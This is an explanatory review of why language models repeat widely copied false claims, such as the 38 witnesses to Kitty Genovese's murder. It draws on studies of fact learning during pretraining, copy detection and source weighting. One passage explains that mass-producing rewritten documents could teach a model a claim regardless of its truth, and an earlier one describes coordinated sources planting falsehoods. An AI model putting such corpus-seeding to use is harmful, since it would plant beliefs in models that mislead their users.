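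Errors of this sort differ from the hallucinations that Kalai and colleagues mostly study, which are plausible falsehoods that a model produces when it has no good information, for example about a stranger's birthday. If 20% of the birthdays in a corpus appear there exactly once, their analysis predicts that a pretrained model will get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. But *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2023) found no statistical reason for pretraining to produce hallucinations about facts that appear more than once. The claim about 38 witnesses appears far more than once, and a model that repeats it is reproducing its corpus faithfully.

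Kalai and colleagues call this "garbage in, garbage out" and leave it out of their proofs, which assume a corpus without errors. Details that appear only in a correction may suffer from both problems. A name that appears in one article about the trial is so rare that the model may invent a replacement, even when the context has led it to the correction.

### Counting and weighing

A person trying to find out whether 38 people watched the murder would care less about how many documents say so than about how much evidence each one adds. The standard way to calculate this is Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds that the claim is true by a factor for each new piece of evidence. The factor is the probability of that evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

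Suppose a newspaper is four times as likely to print such a story if it is true as if it is false, and an archival investigation is ten times as likely to contradict the story if it is false as if it is true. If the odds start even, the newspaper article raises them to 4 to 1, and an investigation that contradicts it then lowers them to 4 to 10, which is a probability of 4/14, or about 29%, that the claim is true. Copies of the article made without checking the claim don't change the odds.

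If the 400 documents were instead treated as independent, each would multiply the odds by 4, for a total factor of 4 to the power 400, a number with 241 digits. Ten corrections that each divided the odds by ten would still leave a factor with 231 digits. The table compares these ways of using the same invented corpus.

| Treatment of the 410 documents | Odds for the claim | Probability |
|---|---|---|
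| Frequency matching | 400 to 10 | 97.6% |
| All 410 independent | 4⁴⁰⁰ to 10¹⁰ | Almost exactly 100% |
| One article, one investigation | 4 to 10 | 29% |
| One article, two independent investigations | 4 to 100 | 4% |
| One article, ten independent investigations | 4 to 10¹⁰ | Less than one in a billion |

The last three rows differ only in how many of the ten corrections were based on original research. If 400 retellings count as one source, it would be inconsistent to count ten corrections as ten when some of them summarize the others. Giving a full factor of ten to each Genovese correction that drew on De May would be the same mistake as counting each textbook as a separate source, although the result would happen to be closer to the truth.

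The starting odds and the factors of four and ten are invented, and a reader who trusts newspapers more would choose different ones. If the article were 40 times more likely to appear when the story was true, weighing it against a single investigation would give odds of 4 to 1 in favour of the claim. The answer depends on the quality of a few sources and hardly at all on the number of copies, though it won't always favour the correction.

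Frequency matching falls between the two approaches. It adds documents up where Bayes' rule multiplies, so it is much less certain than a calculation that treats them all as independent. With 4,000 repetitions and 100 corrections, it would still give 97.6%. But it doesn't discount copies, because each document adds its own terms to the loss and the formula has no term for whether documents share a source. If a model arrived at 29%, its average loss on the invented corpus would be 1.23, more than ten times that of the matching model, and training would push its probability back up. Models might still learn to treat some kinds of source differently, for example when a text names its source, but experiments would be needed to find out.

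### Estimating who copied whom

Weighing evidence in this way requires working out which documents are copies, and copied web pages are seldom labeled. People who merge databases have the same problem. In *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues mention a premature obituary of Steve Jobs and a report of a second bankruptcy at United Airlines as examples of false news that spread across the web. Programs that try to pick the true value when sources disagree are called truth-discovery algorithms.

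*Integrating Conflicting Data* (Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, 2009) gives one of the most useful methods for detecting copying between sources. It looks for shared mistakes, such as the third attack that still appeared in retellings of the Genovese murder decades later. A question usually has one true answer and many false ones, so two careful sources will often agree on the true answer but are unlikely to give the same false one by accident.

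The algorithm compares each pair of sources on all the questions both answer. Dong and colleagues' main test on real data assumed that independent sources are wrong 20% of the time, that each question has 100 possible false answers, and that a copier copies 80% of its answers. Under these settings, each shared true answer multiplies the odds of copying by only 1.2, each shared false answer multiplies them by about 400, and each disagreement divides them by 5. The starting odds are 1 to 4, so a single shared mistake, with no other evidence, raises them to about 100 to 1.

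The algorithm can't tell which shared answers are mistakes until it knows the truth, and it can't find the truth until it knows who copied. It gets round this by going in circles:

1. For every pair of sources, estimate the probability that one depends on the other.
2. Count the votes for each answer, giving each source a vote equal to the probability that it did not copy from the sources already counted.
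3. Treat the answer with the most votes as true.
4. Return to the first step with these answers, and stop when they no longer change.

The discount in the second step is severe when copying is certain. The first source counts as 1 vote, the next as 0.2, the one after that as 0.04, and so on, so the total never exceeds 1.25 votes, however many sources there are. The 400 documents in the invented corpus would get 1.25 votes. The ten corrections would get almost exactly the same if they all came from one investigation, but 10 votes if they came from ten investigations.

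Dong and colleagues illustrate the steps with five sources that list the employers of five researchers. Only one source is right about all five. Two others copied from a third and added errors of their own, so a simple majority vote gets three of the researchers wrong. In its first round, the algorithm assigns a high probability of dependence to every pair that agrees on several answers, including 0.87 for two independent sources that agree only on true ones. Once it has chosen provisional answers, the probability for that independent pair falls to 0.18, while the probabilities for the three dependent sources stay near 1. The algorithm ends up with four of the five researchers right. A fuller version, which also estimates each source's accuracy and gives accurate sources more weight, gets all five right.

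They then tested it on 24,364 listings of computer science books from 877 online bookshops, which often disagreed about who wrote each book. They checked the results against the covers of 100 randomly chosen books. A majority vote got 71% right. Discounting copies raised this to 83%, also estimating the shops' accuracy to 87%, and allowing for similar spellings and lists to 89%. The ten shops that others seemed to copy most were not especially reliable, and a majority vote among those ten alone was right only 58% of the time.

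Accuracy estimates can make results worse if the program ignores copying. In simulations where most sources were copiers, weighting sources by their apparent accuracy did worse than a plain majority vote, because sources that agree with their copies look accurate. *Data Fusion* (2015), a later overview, cites a comparison on two further sets of web data in which considering accuracy and copying together also worked better.

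*A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) points out that looking for shared mistakes doesn't work when the copied source is accurate, because there are few mistakes to share. This limitation matters a good deal for canonical claims. Dong and colleagues simulated groups of sources that tried to plant a false answer among 25 honest sources. When the planters copied everything from one another, even 1,000 of them could not plant a single falsehood. Four were enough when they were right about everything else and gave a fifth of their answers independently. Planting five falsehoods at once took more than 700.

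Psychology textbooks are much like the group of four. They are accurate about most things and differ in many details, but they share a false story about Kitty Genovese. An algorithm that rated them by their record would probably accept that story too.

The algorithm also assumes one true answer per question. It works on a single snapshot, so it can't use dates to see who published first. The fuller version may never converge, so Dong and colleagues stop it when its answers start to oscillate. Ba, Berti-Equille and colleagues conclude in *VERA* that no truth-discovery method suits every case of checking online information. A training corpus would also be harder to handle than a set of book listings, because someone would first have to extract the claims from billions of pages of prose and match those that mean the same thing, which pretraining does not do.

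### Models trained on contradictory answers

The argument for frequency matching describes an ideal model. Real models might still favour true statements, for example because true statements often follow from general rules, which are easier to learn than exceptions. Krestnikov (2026) tested this in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* by training small models from scratch on text that contradicts itself.

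Krestnikov wrote a program that generated 5,000 mathematics problems with step-by-step solutions, covering arithmetic, factoring, equations and differentiation. Each problem appeared in the corpus twice, once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. In one version of the corpus, the wrong solutions contained random slips. In another, they all followed a consistent false rule, such as always expanding *a*(*b* + *c*) to *ab* + *c*. The main models had between 3.5 million and 86 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have.

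Krestnikov added up the probabilities of the correct solution and every wrong solution that the program could have produced, about 12 per problem on average, and calculated the correct solution's share of the total. When half the texts are correct, a model that merely matches frequencies scores exactly 50%, however many kinds of error there are. Comparing the correct answer with each wrong one separately would make it look as if the same model favoured the truth. If the other half of the texts were split evenly among five wrong answers, for example, the model would give the correct answer 50% and each wrong answer 10%.

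The table gives the main results for the models with 86 million parameters, which are averages over two or four training runs.

| Wrong solutions in the corpus | Share expected from frequency matching | Share the correct solution received |
|---|---|---|
| One random error per problem | 50% | 59.0% |
| One consistent false rule | 50% | 48.8% |
| Two random errors per problem | 33.3% | 44.9% |
| Four random errors per problem | 20% | 36.1% |

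The correct solution did only a little better against random errors than its frequency would suggest. A separate corpus, built differently, gave 59.4%. The pairwise method made the effect look much bigger, with the correct solution beating the actual error in 87.4% of comparisons. The smaller models in the main experiment did not favor correct solutions, with shares of 18.6% to 44.1%, partly because small models tend to spread probability over solutions that never appeared in the corpus.

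With two or four random errors per problem, the correct solution's share fell but stayed well above the baseline. Some of this gain comes from length, because shorter solutions tend to get more probability. When Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length, the shares were 40.9% and 31.4%, still 7.6 and 11.4 points above their baselines. Each condition had two training runs. Krestnikov concludes that the preference does not shrink as the number of errors increases, but does not claim that it grows.

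Models of every size showed no preference for the truth over a consistent false rule. The truth's share ranged from 43.5% to 48.8%, or from 46.7% to 49.3% when Krestnikov compared only solutions of equal length. Models with up to 3 billion parameters also showed no preference, with shares between 49.3% and 50.7%. The one exception was a false rule that spoiled only the first multiplication and left the rest of the working correct. Against that rule, the truth's share was 55.6% at 86 million parameters. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, so it remains unclear which features of a false rule make it do as well as the truth.

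Krestnikov also trained larger models on errors that depended on a digit visible in the problem, so a model could learn to predict which error would appear. The correct solution's share fell to about 43%, below the baseline, in models with 418 million to 3 billion parameters. These models still gave the correct solution more probability than the specific error in the corpus, and Krestnikov could not tell whether they had shifted towards the errors or only become less sure of the right answer.

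Frequency had a large effect when the errors were consistent. When 60% of the texts followed the false rule, the smallest model rated the false solution higher in 72% of pairs. At 80%, it did so in 90% of pairs. Pairwise comparison doesn't inflate these results as it did for random errors, because a consistent rule produces only one wrong answer per problem.

Krestnikov, the sole author, has withdrawn much of the explanation in the first version of this preprint. That version claimed that training favours whichever set of answers compresses best, so a more complicated false system should be at a greater disadvantage. Two experiments seemed to support this, but the effect vanished when Krestnikov rescored them against all the possible errors. In one, going from one false rule to two raised the correct solution's success rate in paired comparisons from 47% to 79%, but its share of the probability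 barely changed, from 47.9% to 47.8%. Krestnikov keeps compression as a motivation and makes no claims about commercial models. The retractions make the paper's measurements more convincing, because the scoring method was strict enough to overturn the author's own theory.

### When the retellings agree

Nearly all of this evidence comes from mathematics, where the correct answer follows from rules that also apply in thousands of other training problems. A wrong answer from a random slip follows no such rule, so the model can predict it only by memorising it. A model also can't use other murders to work out how many people saw a particular one, so the true figure probably has little of the advantage over false ones that correct answers have in mathematics.

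Krestnikov also tested prose, using 20,000 paragraphs from Wikipedia. In one version, the altered paragraphs used the same substitutions throughout, so every "France" became "Japan" and every "Paris" became "Tokyo". Half the training paragraphs were true and half were altered. The models rated the true paragraph higher in 46% to 49% of cases, which is no better than chance. The test with random substitutions had no usable baseline, so there is no prose result to compare with the 59%.

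The canonical claim about Kitty Genovese is closer to the consistent rule than to the random slips. If 400 writers had each misremembered the number of witnesses differently, their errors would have split the probability, and a model's most likely answer might have been the right one even though most documents were wrong. But nearly all of them copied 38 from a common source, directly or through a textbook, so their errors don't cancel out.

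The corrections disagree with one another. Some put the number of eyewitnesses at about six, Cook's count from the police interviews was 49, and Manning and colleagues reject 38 without giving another number. A model that matched these frequencies would divide the corrections' 2.4% among several answers. If four of the ten corrections said six, the most likely alternative to 38 would have a probability of about 1%.

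## How many repetitions, and in what wording, teach a model a fact

The 97.6% that frequency matching gives the story of the 38 witnesses applies to a model that has reached the lowest possible loss, which real models do not reach. A real model has a limited number of exposures to each fact (times it trains on a text that states the fact), and it forgets some of what it learned while it trains on other text. Both problems are worst for rare facts, which include corrections.

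### Gains and losses during training

Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, followed this process one training step at a time, a step being a single adjustment of the parameters. They used OLMo, a family of models whose developers publish the training data and checkpoints, copies of the model saved during training. They resumed training a 7-billion-parameter checkpoint, which had already trained on about 500 billion tokens, on the original data. Every 100 steps, they replaced part of that data with a passage about something that doesn't exist, such as the fortieth government of Mars. After ten exposures, they returned to ordinary text.

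Learning was measured at each step by the log probability the model gave to the words completing a statement from a passage in its training data. This log probability jumped after each exposure to the passage, then fell while the model trained on other text, and the next exposure added to what remained. Forgetting followed a power law, so it was fast at first and then slowed. The first exposure produced the largest gain. A model with 1 billion parameters gained less per exposure than one with 7 billion, but later checkpoints learned new facts no more readily than earlier checkpoints did.

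An invented example shows how this could affect a correction. Suppose training takes 100,000 steps and the 410 documents from the invented corpus are spread evenly over them, so the model sees the claim every 250 steps and a correction every 10,000. Suppose also that each exposure adds one unit to the log probability of what the text states, and half of any gain disappears every 1,000 steps. Between two exposures to the claim, the model keeps 2^(−250/1000), or 84.1%, of its earlier gains. The total gain from the claim levels off at 1/(1 − 0.841), or about 6.3 units, just after each exposure and 5.3 just before the next. A correction also adds one unit, but only about a thousandth of it is left when the next correction arrives.

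Real forgetting slows down with time, so more of the correction would survive than this, and later exposures to the claim would add less than the first. Even so, a model can retain one fact throughout training and another only briefly, although it learns both in the same way. Being published later doesn't help the correction, because developers generally shuffle the documents before training, so the 2016 obituary of Moseley is as likely to come before Gansberg's article as after it.

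### Recall rises with frequency

Researchers measured the cumulative effect of repetition in finished models before they measured the gain from each repetition. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the training documents that mentioned both the subject and the answer of each of thousands of quiz questions, such as Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of questions correctly when there were around ten such documents and over 55% when there were around 10,000.

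Human annotators, given the relevant text, did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that rare facts don't simply make harder questions. To test for cause and effect, Kandpal and colleagues also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice, the second time without the documents relevant to a sample of questions, removing about 30% of the corpus. The second model did much worse on questions that had lost many documents and about the same on questions that had lost few, because the first model had already got most of those wrong.

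Their counts overstate how often a model sees a fact. Of the 300 documents they read, only 33% contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some of it. Ten documents counted as relevant may therefore amount to three or four exposures to the fact. The counts can also include documents that deny the fact, as a raw count of pages on the Genovese murder can.

In *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested OLMo checkpoints from different stages of training on 1,197 simple questions, such as where France's capital is, in twelve languages. By step 30,000, the logarithm of a fact's frequency in the training data correlated at 0.95 with the probability of a correct answer. At step 400,000, after about 1.7 trillion tokens, the correlation was still 0.93. The model answered about 80% of the English questions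 correctly by step 50,000 and improved little after that.

Frequency predicts whether a model recalls an individual fact less well than those correlations suggest. Liu and colleagues found that a threshold of 108 documents best separated the English facts the model recalled from those it missed, and this rule classified 82% of the facts correctly. Since the model recalled about 80% of the English facts, guessing "recalled" every time would have done nearly as well. In other languages, the model also recalled some facts that were rare in that language but common in English. This effect was small and mostly involved names, but it could let a claim common in English turn up in Catalan or Turkish answers.

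Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on 210 billion tokens that included planted answers to standard test questions. Four copies of an answer raised the model's accuracy by about one percentage point, and 144 copies raised it by 19.

Larger models recall more facts, but it's unclear whether they improve mainly on rare facts or common ones. Christoph, Ploner and colleagues (2025), in *From Data to Knowledge*, trained eight models with between 172 million and 432 million parameters on English Wikipedia. The models chose the right answer for 26% to 33% of the facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times, and for 79% to 89% of the more frequent ones. The larger models did better mainly on the rarer facts. Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues (2025), in *LMEnt*, also trained models of different sizes on Wikipedia, but their larger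 models did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages and hardly any better on rarer ones. These results may conflict less than they seem to, because the two studies counted frequency differently, and the first had models choose from a list of answers while the second had them produce the answer themselves.

### What frequency leaves out

Gottesman and colleagues marked every mention of a person, place or thing in their corpus, including nicknames and pronouns, so they knew which facts the model saw at each training step. They tested a model with 1 billion parameters every 20,000 steps. It forgot 5.2% of the facts that had appeared in over 1,000 passages and learned 8% of those that had appeared in ten or fewer. On the whole, it still learned frequent facts better.

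Part of the explanation may be whether passages use names. Among the most frequent facts, the ones the model got right had appeared more often in passages that named both the subject and the answer, instead of using a pronoun or a phrase like "the 47th president". This is a correlation, and Gottesman and colleagues suggest testing whether naming is the cause by replacing indirect mentions with names. If it is, a model would learn less from a correction that refers to "the newspaper's figure" and "the victim" than from one that repeats the name Kitty Genovese and gives a number.

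Frequent facts were also harder to override with a prompt. Gottesman and colleagues gave the model a false statement followed by the start of the same sentence, as in "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". Early in training, the model completed the sentence with the new answer in 58% to 78% of cases. After about one pass through the corpus, it did so much less often when the subject and the original answer frequently appeared together. The subject's association with the false answer also had an effect, though a smaller one. This is some evidence for the worry that a user could paste in the Genovese trial testimony and still be told there were 38 witnesses, but the model was small and had not been trained to follow instructions.

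A model may also recognise a fact when asked about it in one direction but not in the other. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, give the example of an OLMo model that agreed that the footballer Diego Maradona had a sibling named Raul Maradona but not that Raul had a sibling named Diego. They counted how often names appear in OLMo's training data and tested four relations that work both ways: siblings, spouses, twin towns and places that border each other. Models recognised a fact more often when the question went from the frequent name to the rare one. The direction made no significant difference when both names were frequent.

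The canonical story is fairly safe from this problem because both the murder and the 38 witnesses are famous, but the details of its correction are more vulnerable. A model may be more likely to mention Robert Mozer, who shouted at the killer, when asked about Genovese than to identify him when asked who Mozer was. This is an extrapolation, because He et al. tested only yes-or-no recognition of symmetrical facts.

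### The same words or different words

These counts largely ignore differences between documents. The first strong evidence that wording matters came from Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*. They trained models on biographies of invented people, then trained them to answer questions about some of those people and tested them on questions about the rest. With one biography per person, the models answered 9.7% of the questions correctly. With five, each giving the same facts in different words and a different order, they answered 96.6% correctly. Replacing pronouns with the person's full name also helped, which fits the result on indirect mentions.

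Varied wording mattered less when the training text already included questions and answers. In a companion paper, Part 3.2 of *Physics of Language Models* (2023), Allen-Zhu and Li report that models trained on biographies and questions together got over 85% right with a single biography per person. Quizzes and revision notes on the web present famous stories in this form, but few people write quiz questions about failed replications.

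Other researchers found much less benefit from rewording. Chang and colleagues compared ten identical exposures to a passage with ten paraphrased ones. The identical passages produced larger gains but faster forgetting, so by step 2,000 both groups were at about the same level. With paraphrasing, however, the model knew a passage's statements almost as well in other words as in the original wording. *FictionalQA* (2025), which also uses made-up events, likewise concludes that the conditions for memorising wording may differ from those for learning the fact.

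Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, attribute the disagreement to batch size, the number of text sequences processed before each parameter update. Allen-Zhu and Li used batches of 96, and Chang and colleagues used 2,048. An injected document makes up much of a small batch. In Lee and colleagues' runs with batches of 64, answers improved for about 20 exposures to identical text and then got sharply worse, while rotating through nine paraphrases kept them improving for about 40. Larger batches mixed in more ordinary text, which prevented most of the damage, and with batches of 256, identical copies worked as well as paraphrases or slightly better.

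This account is plausible, though it is based on six documents, and the two earlier experiments also differed in their models, texts and tests. Lee and colleagues say Chang and colleagues found that paraphrasing made factual learning worse, but this overstates the conflict because the two conditions finished about level. Either way, swapping words around probably has little effect in the large batches typical of pretraining.

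Lee and colleagues found that deeper rewriting helps much more. They took 36 recent documents (computer science papers, legal opinions and medical case reports) and had a language model rewrite each as a textbook chapter, a blog post and a set of questions and answers. They then resumed training OLMo-2 models for 100 steps, adding this material to each batch. Every condition contained the same number of tokens about the documents. The table gives the results for a model with 7 billion parameters and batches of 1,024, the setting closest to ordinary pretraining. A log probability nearer zero means that the model gave the original phrase a higher probability.

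| Text added to training | Factual questions right | Inference questions right | Log probability of the original phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.3% | 41.3% | −16.30 |
| Exact copies | 37.2% | 42.1% | −10.00 |
| Original and nine paraphrases | 37.5% | 41.7% | −10.33 |
| Original, paraphrases and rewritten versions | 40.3% | 49.2% | −9.56 |
| Rewritten versions only | 42.3% | 50.9% | −11.99 |

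Exact copies made the original phrases far more likely but barely improved the answers. The rewritten versions alone raised the likelihood of those phrases least and improved the answers most, even though the factual questions came straight from sentences in the original. The gains in answers were modest, at most eight points on factual questions and ten on inference. They appeared in models with 7 billion parameters or more and grew with model size, while a model with 1 billion gained little. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern with blog posts and other pages written by people, but they had these for only two documents.

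Lee and colleagues also varied which model did the rewriting, using eleven setups. The results hardly changed, and the rewriter that knew least about the subjects produced the most effective text. This is a discouraging result about the spread of canonical claims, since a retelling seems to teach a model just as well when its writer knows nothing beyond the text being retold. They didn't test what happens when the original is wrong, but nothing in next-token prediction would make a false story harder to learn this way.

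### Facts tied to one kind of text

If a fact appears in only one kind of text, a model may fail to produce it in others. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) isolated this effect with four-layer transformers, which are tiny by current standards. They invented 100 facts, each a pair of symbols, and ten templates for the surrounding text, then varied how many templates each fact appeared in.

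Every model eventually learned its facts in the templates it had trained on, though a greater variety of templates often slowed this. Recall in templates that were new for a fact depended on how the templates differed. For some template designs, a model trained on each fact in very few templates never learned to recall it in the others, however long it trained. Intermediate variety worked best when training was short, but the greatest variety worked better with longer training.

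O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026), in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?*, come closest to testing a correction, because most of their invented facts contradict ordinary knowledge, for example that a certain metal melts when cooled. They taught these facts to Qwen3 models with 4 or 8 billion parameters by training them further after pretraining. In one condition, the model trained repeatedly on the same statement in two fixed formats. In the other, it trained on 24 varied examples, including questions, consequences and contrasts with the belief that the fact contradicts.

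Models trained on repeated statements of a fact could often state it but not use it. They scored 26 to 28 percentage points higher when graders accepted any answer containing the fact than when graders required an answer to the question. Varied examples cut this gap to 3 or 4 points. More repetition didn't help on questions that required applying the fact.

The difference was larger when O'Neill and colleagues taught twenty facts in a row. The model correctly answered 1% of questions about the earlier facts when all the training used repeated statements, and 46% when it used varied examples. A follow-up showed that this depended on how the later facts were taught. The model kept about 45% accuracy on the original fact when the later facts came as varied examples, however it had learned the original, and about 8% when they came as repeated statements.

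Forgetting was often incomplete. When the model failed every question about a fact, the statement of that fact typically kept 69% of the log probability it had gained during training. A model can therefore fail to give a correction when asked and still assign the correction's wording an unusually high probability.

### What this means for reprints, retellings and corrections

In the invented corpus, 100 reprints and 300 retellings support the claim. Training on the reprints makes a model better at continuing Gansberg's opening sentence. But people who ask how many witnesses saw the murder will use different words, and the retellings are closer to their wording. The retellings include the textbook chapter, the lecture notes and the blog post, which are much like the versions that Lee and colleagues found most effective. A retelling probably does more than a reprint to make a model answer that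 there were 38 witnesses.

The evidence that varied wording teaches a fact better than exact repetition is strongest in small or artificial settings. In the most realistic test, the advantage was a few percentage points. None of these experiments compared reprints and retellings of a single false claim in a full pretraining run. Exact copies also raised the scores a little, so large models can make some use of verbatim text.

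Corrections are fewer and less varied than the claims they correct. In the Genovese case, they are mostly long articles by people who had looked into the murder, plus an obituary and an editor's note. Apart from the occasional classroom story, few resemble a quick explanation or an answer to a direct question. Given Behnia and colleagues' results, a model could learn the content of such articles and reproduce it in similar articles but not in a chat. This would add to the effect of frequency matching, which already favours the correction only when a text opens like an archival review.

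### Facts seen once

Some details appear only once in a corpus, in a correction. Kalai and Vempala's theorem about facts that appear once rests on the Good–Turing estimate, an older statistical argument. If you remove one randomly chosen mention of a birthday from a corpus, the remaining text lacks that birthday only if it was mentioned exactly once. The share of birthday mentions that are the only mention of that birthday therefore estimates how often a birthday mentioned in new text will be missing from the corpus. A calibrated model must give about that much probability to birthdays it did not see in training, and because no rule links a person to a date, nearly all of that probability goes to wrong dates.

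The theorem covers facts that appear only once, so it doesn't guarantee that a model will learn a fact it sees twice. The experiments suggest that two exposures are seldom enough. Christoph and colleagues' models missed at least two-thirds of the facts that appeared fewer than 1,024 times.

### How much text a correction would need

Bordt and Pawelczyk tried to measure how much text a small model needs to learn something new. They took four of the fictional passages from Chang and colleagues' collection and had a language model paraphrase each one 10,000 times. Every 1,000 steps, a program checked the probability the small model assigned to the answers to very specific questions about the passages. If the probability was below a rising target, the program roughly doubled the number of paraphrases in the next stretch of training, and if it was above, the program halved it.

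By the end, the program had inserted 26 million tokens (0.012% of the training data), or about 6.5 million (0.003%) for each passage. The model then answered 25% of the questions correctly. Bordt and Pawelczyk call the 0.003% an approximation, because the amount inserted varied during training and the paraphrases came from a weak model and may have been less informative than natural text.

Set beside the other experiments, it is a very large amount.

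| Experiment | Model size (parameters) | Text about the fact | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kandpal and colleagues, quiz questions | 176 billion | About 10 documents naming subject and answer | 25% right |
| Liu and colleagues, simple facts in English | 7 billion | 108 documents naming subject and answer | Best dividing line between recalled and missed facts |
| Bordt and Pawelczyk, planted test answers | 1.5 billion | 144 copies | Accuracy up 19 points |
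| Bordt and Pawelczyk, fictional passages | 1.5 billion | About 6.5 million tokens | 25% right |

Some of the spread comes from the size of the models and some from the questions. A model that has learned that Dante was an Italian poet has a fair chance of guessing Florence, but nothing else in a corpus helps it answer questions about an imaginary government of Mars. The program also used text to keep the model's knowledge up to the target throughout training, when a burst of paraphrases near the end might have needed less text. For the Genovese correction, tens or hundreds of documents seem more realistic than millions of tokens, at least in a large model, since it has already learned a great deal about the case.

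It is also unclear how the requirement grows with the corpus. OLMo 2's full training data contain about 3.9 trillion tokens, and 0.003% of that would be nearly 120 million tokens per passage. In experiments with planted documents, some learned behaviour depended on the absolute number of documents, not on their share of the corpus. If facts worked the same way, 6.5 million tokens would be enough in the larger corpus too.

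Learning the correction isn't enough, because the model has usually learned the claim as well. The invented corpus has ten corrections and 400 repetitions of the claim. Under frequency matching, it would need 390 more corrections to make the correction as likely as the claim after an opening that both kinds of document share. The corrections would also have to agree on an answer. Much less text might be enough if the model only had to produce the correction when a user mentions the trial record.

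At 1,000 tokens each, 390 documents come to 390,000 tokens, a negligible part of any modern corpus. Lee and colleagues' results suggest writing them as explanations, questions and answers, and textbook passages that give the corrected account in full, with few exact copies. A language model could write them all from one good article in an afternoon. But they would add no evidence about the murder, and the method would work equally well for a mistaken correction. If someone had rewritten Gary Taubes's 1995 article hundreds of times in this way, a model might now doubt the link between alcohol and breast cancer.

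## Do models weigh who says something or how often it is said?

Rewriting one article hundreds of times can teach a model its contents only if training responds more to the amount of text than to its origin. Researchers have studied this in two settings. Some put conflicting texts into a model's prompt and record which version it repeats. This doesn't change the model's parameters, and any effect ends with the conversation. Others put the texts into the training data, where each exposure adjusts the parameters. The model then no longer has the texts in front of it when it answers questions.

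A model can compare two documents in its prompt, but not two documents it trained on thousands of steps apart. A bias that shows up in prompts may therefore be absent from training, and a model that handles the sources in a prompt sensibly may still have learned whichever version of a story its corpus repeated most.

### Conflicting sources in a prompt

Many chatbots search the web or a database and add the documents they find to the prompt before answering. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) tested how 13 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, respond when those documents disagree.

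They used 373 invented people, buildings, events and other entities, so no model could have learned the right answer in training. In each test, they showed the model two tables about the same entity that differed in one detail, such as a person's nationality, and asked it to choose between the two answers. There were 7,440 such pairs. They also invented the sources, which were government agencies (such as the civil registry of a fictional town), newspapers, people with common American names, and social media accounts.

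Schuster and colleagues measured the probability of each answer without sources, then how much it changed when they added sources. If an answer's probability rises from 50% to 70% when a government agency backs it and a social media account backs the alternative, the sources have shifted it by 20 percentage points. The researchers tested each pair of tables in both orders because many models favour a table based on its position.

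Every model favoured a table with a source over one marked as having none. The models also ranked the four kinds of source consistently, and 11 of the 13 put both government agencies and newspapers above people and social media accounts. In the combined ranking, government came first and newspapers second. Newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers were favoured over smaller ones, while a person's age, gender or academic title made little difference.

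Models don't always favour the source they say is more credible. Schuster and colleagues compared models' stated preferences with their behaviour across 195 combinations of model and source contrast. The stated preference was in the same direction as the behaviour but significantly stronger in 139 combinations, and in the opposite direction in 38.

The next experiment added support for social media accounts, the weakest kind of source. A government agency backed one table, and social media accounts backed the other in one of three ways. The results table shows how far each arrangement moved the average result from the ordinary case, in which each side had one table.

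| Support for the social media version | Accounts named | Copies of the table | Average change | Version favoured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One account, table printed twice | 1 | 2 | 30.04 points | Social media |
| Two accounts, one table each | 2 | 2 | 33.90 points | Social media |
| Two accounts named above a single table | 2 | 1 | 6.17 points | Government |

Printing a table a second time added about 30 points, while a second account added only about 4 to 6. A table posted twice by the same account reversed the ranking in all 13 models. A reader could defensibly ignore a second account, since two strangers with identical tables may have copied from each other, but that reader would also have to ignore the same account's repeat. Repetition had an even larger effect when neither table had a source, so the models did give the sources some weight.

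Schuster and colleagues told the models to assess the credibility of the sources and added that "simple repetition of information should not influence your choice". These instructions weakened the effect of repetition, but in most cases they didn't restore the original ranking.

### Training a model to ignore repeated tables

As a remedy, they trained a copy of Gemma-3-4B, one of the smallest models, using a frozen copy as its teacher. The student received prompts in which one table appeared twice, and training pushed its probabilities towards those the teacher gave when each table appeared once. A smaller part of the loss kept the student close to the teacher on ordinary prompts. The training data covered 12 of the invented entities, with newspapers and people as sources. The tests used the other 361 entities, with government agencies and social media accounts as sources.

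This, together with an instruction to consider credibility, cut the effect of repetition from 45.9 points to 9.55 when a government agency was set against a table without a source. The student kept 72.5% of the teacher's original preference for the agency. When the agency was set against a social media account, the effect of repetition fell from 33.2 points to 7.2, and the preference for the agency rose from 3.4 points to 9.1.

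This shows that the bias isn't a fixed property of such models, but the test covered only one small model, two possible answers and tidy English tables. Schuster and colleagues don't know whether the method would work on realistic prompts. They also point out that removing the duplicate table would have worked just as well in their experiment, though removing duplicates is much harder in a real collection of documents.

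The remedy also preserves the teacher's ranking of sources, even if that ranking is poor. For the Genovese murder, a ranking with government first and newspapers second would favour a police commissioner's remark and a front-page story over the analysis by Joseph De May, a private citizen. Schuster and colleagues accept that no ranking suits every question, and mention a 1951 experiment in which Americans found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper Pravda.

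### Sources that a model has reason to doubt

A model can misjudge how reliable a source is, or judge it correctly but fail to use that judgement. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) credits Learn2Discern, a test built from altered answers attributed to real news sites, with separating these two failures.

*How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026) rules out misjudgement of a source's reliability by stating it in the prompt. The model answers a multiple-choice question after reading that an independent predictor chose, say, option D. The prompt says how often the predictor is right and that it otherwise picks at random among the three wrong options. If the predictor is right 25% of the time, it picks D equally often whether D is right or wrong, so by Bayes' rule its choice should not affect the model's answer. If it is right 0% of the time, D must be wrong.

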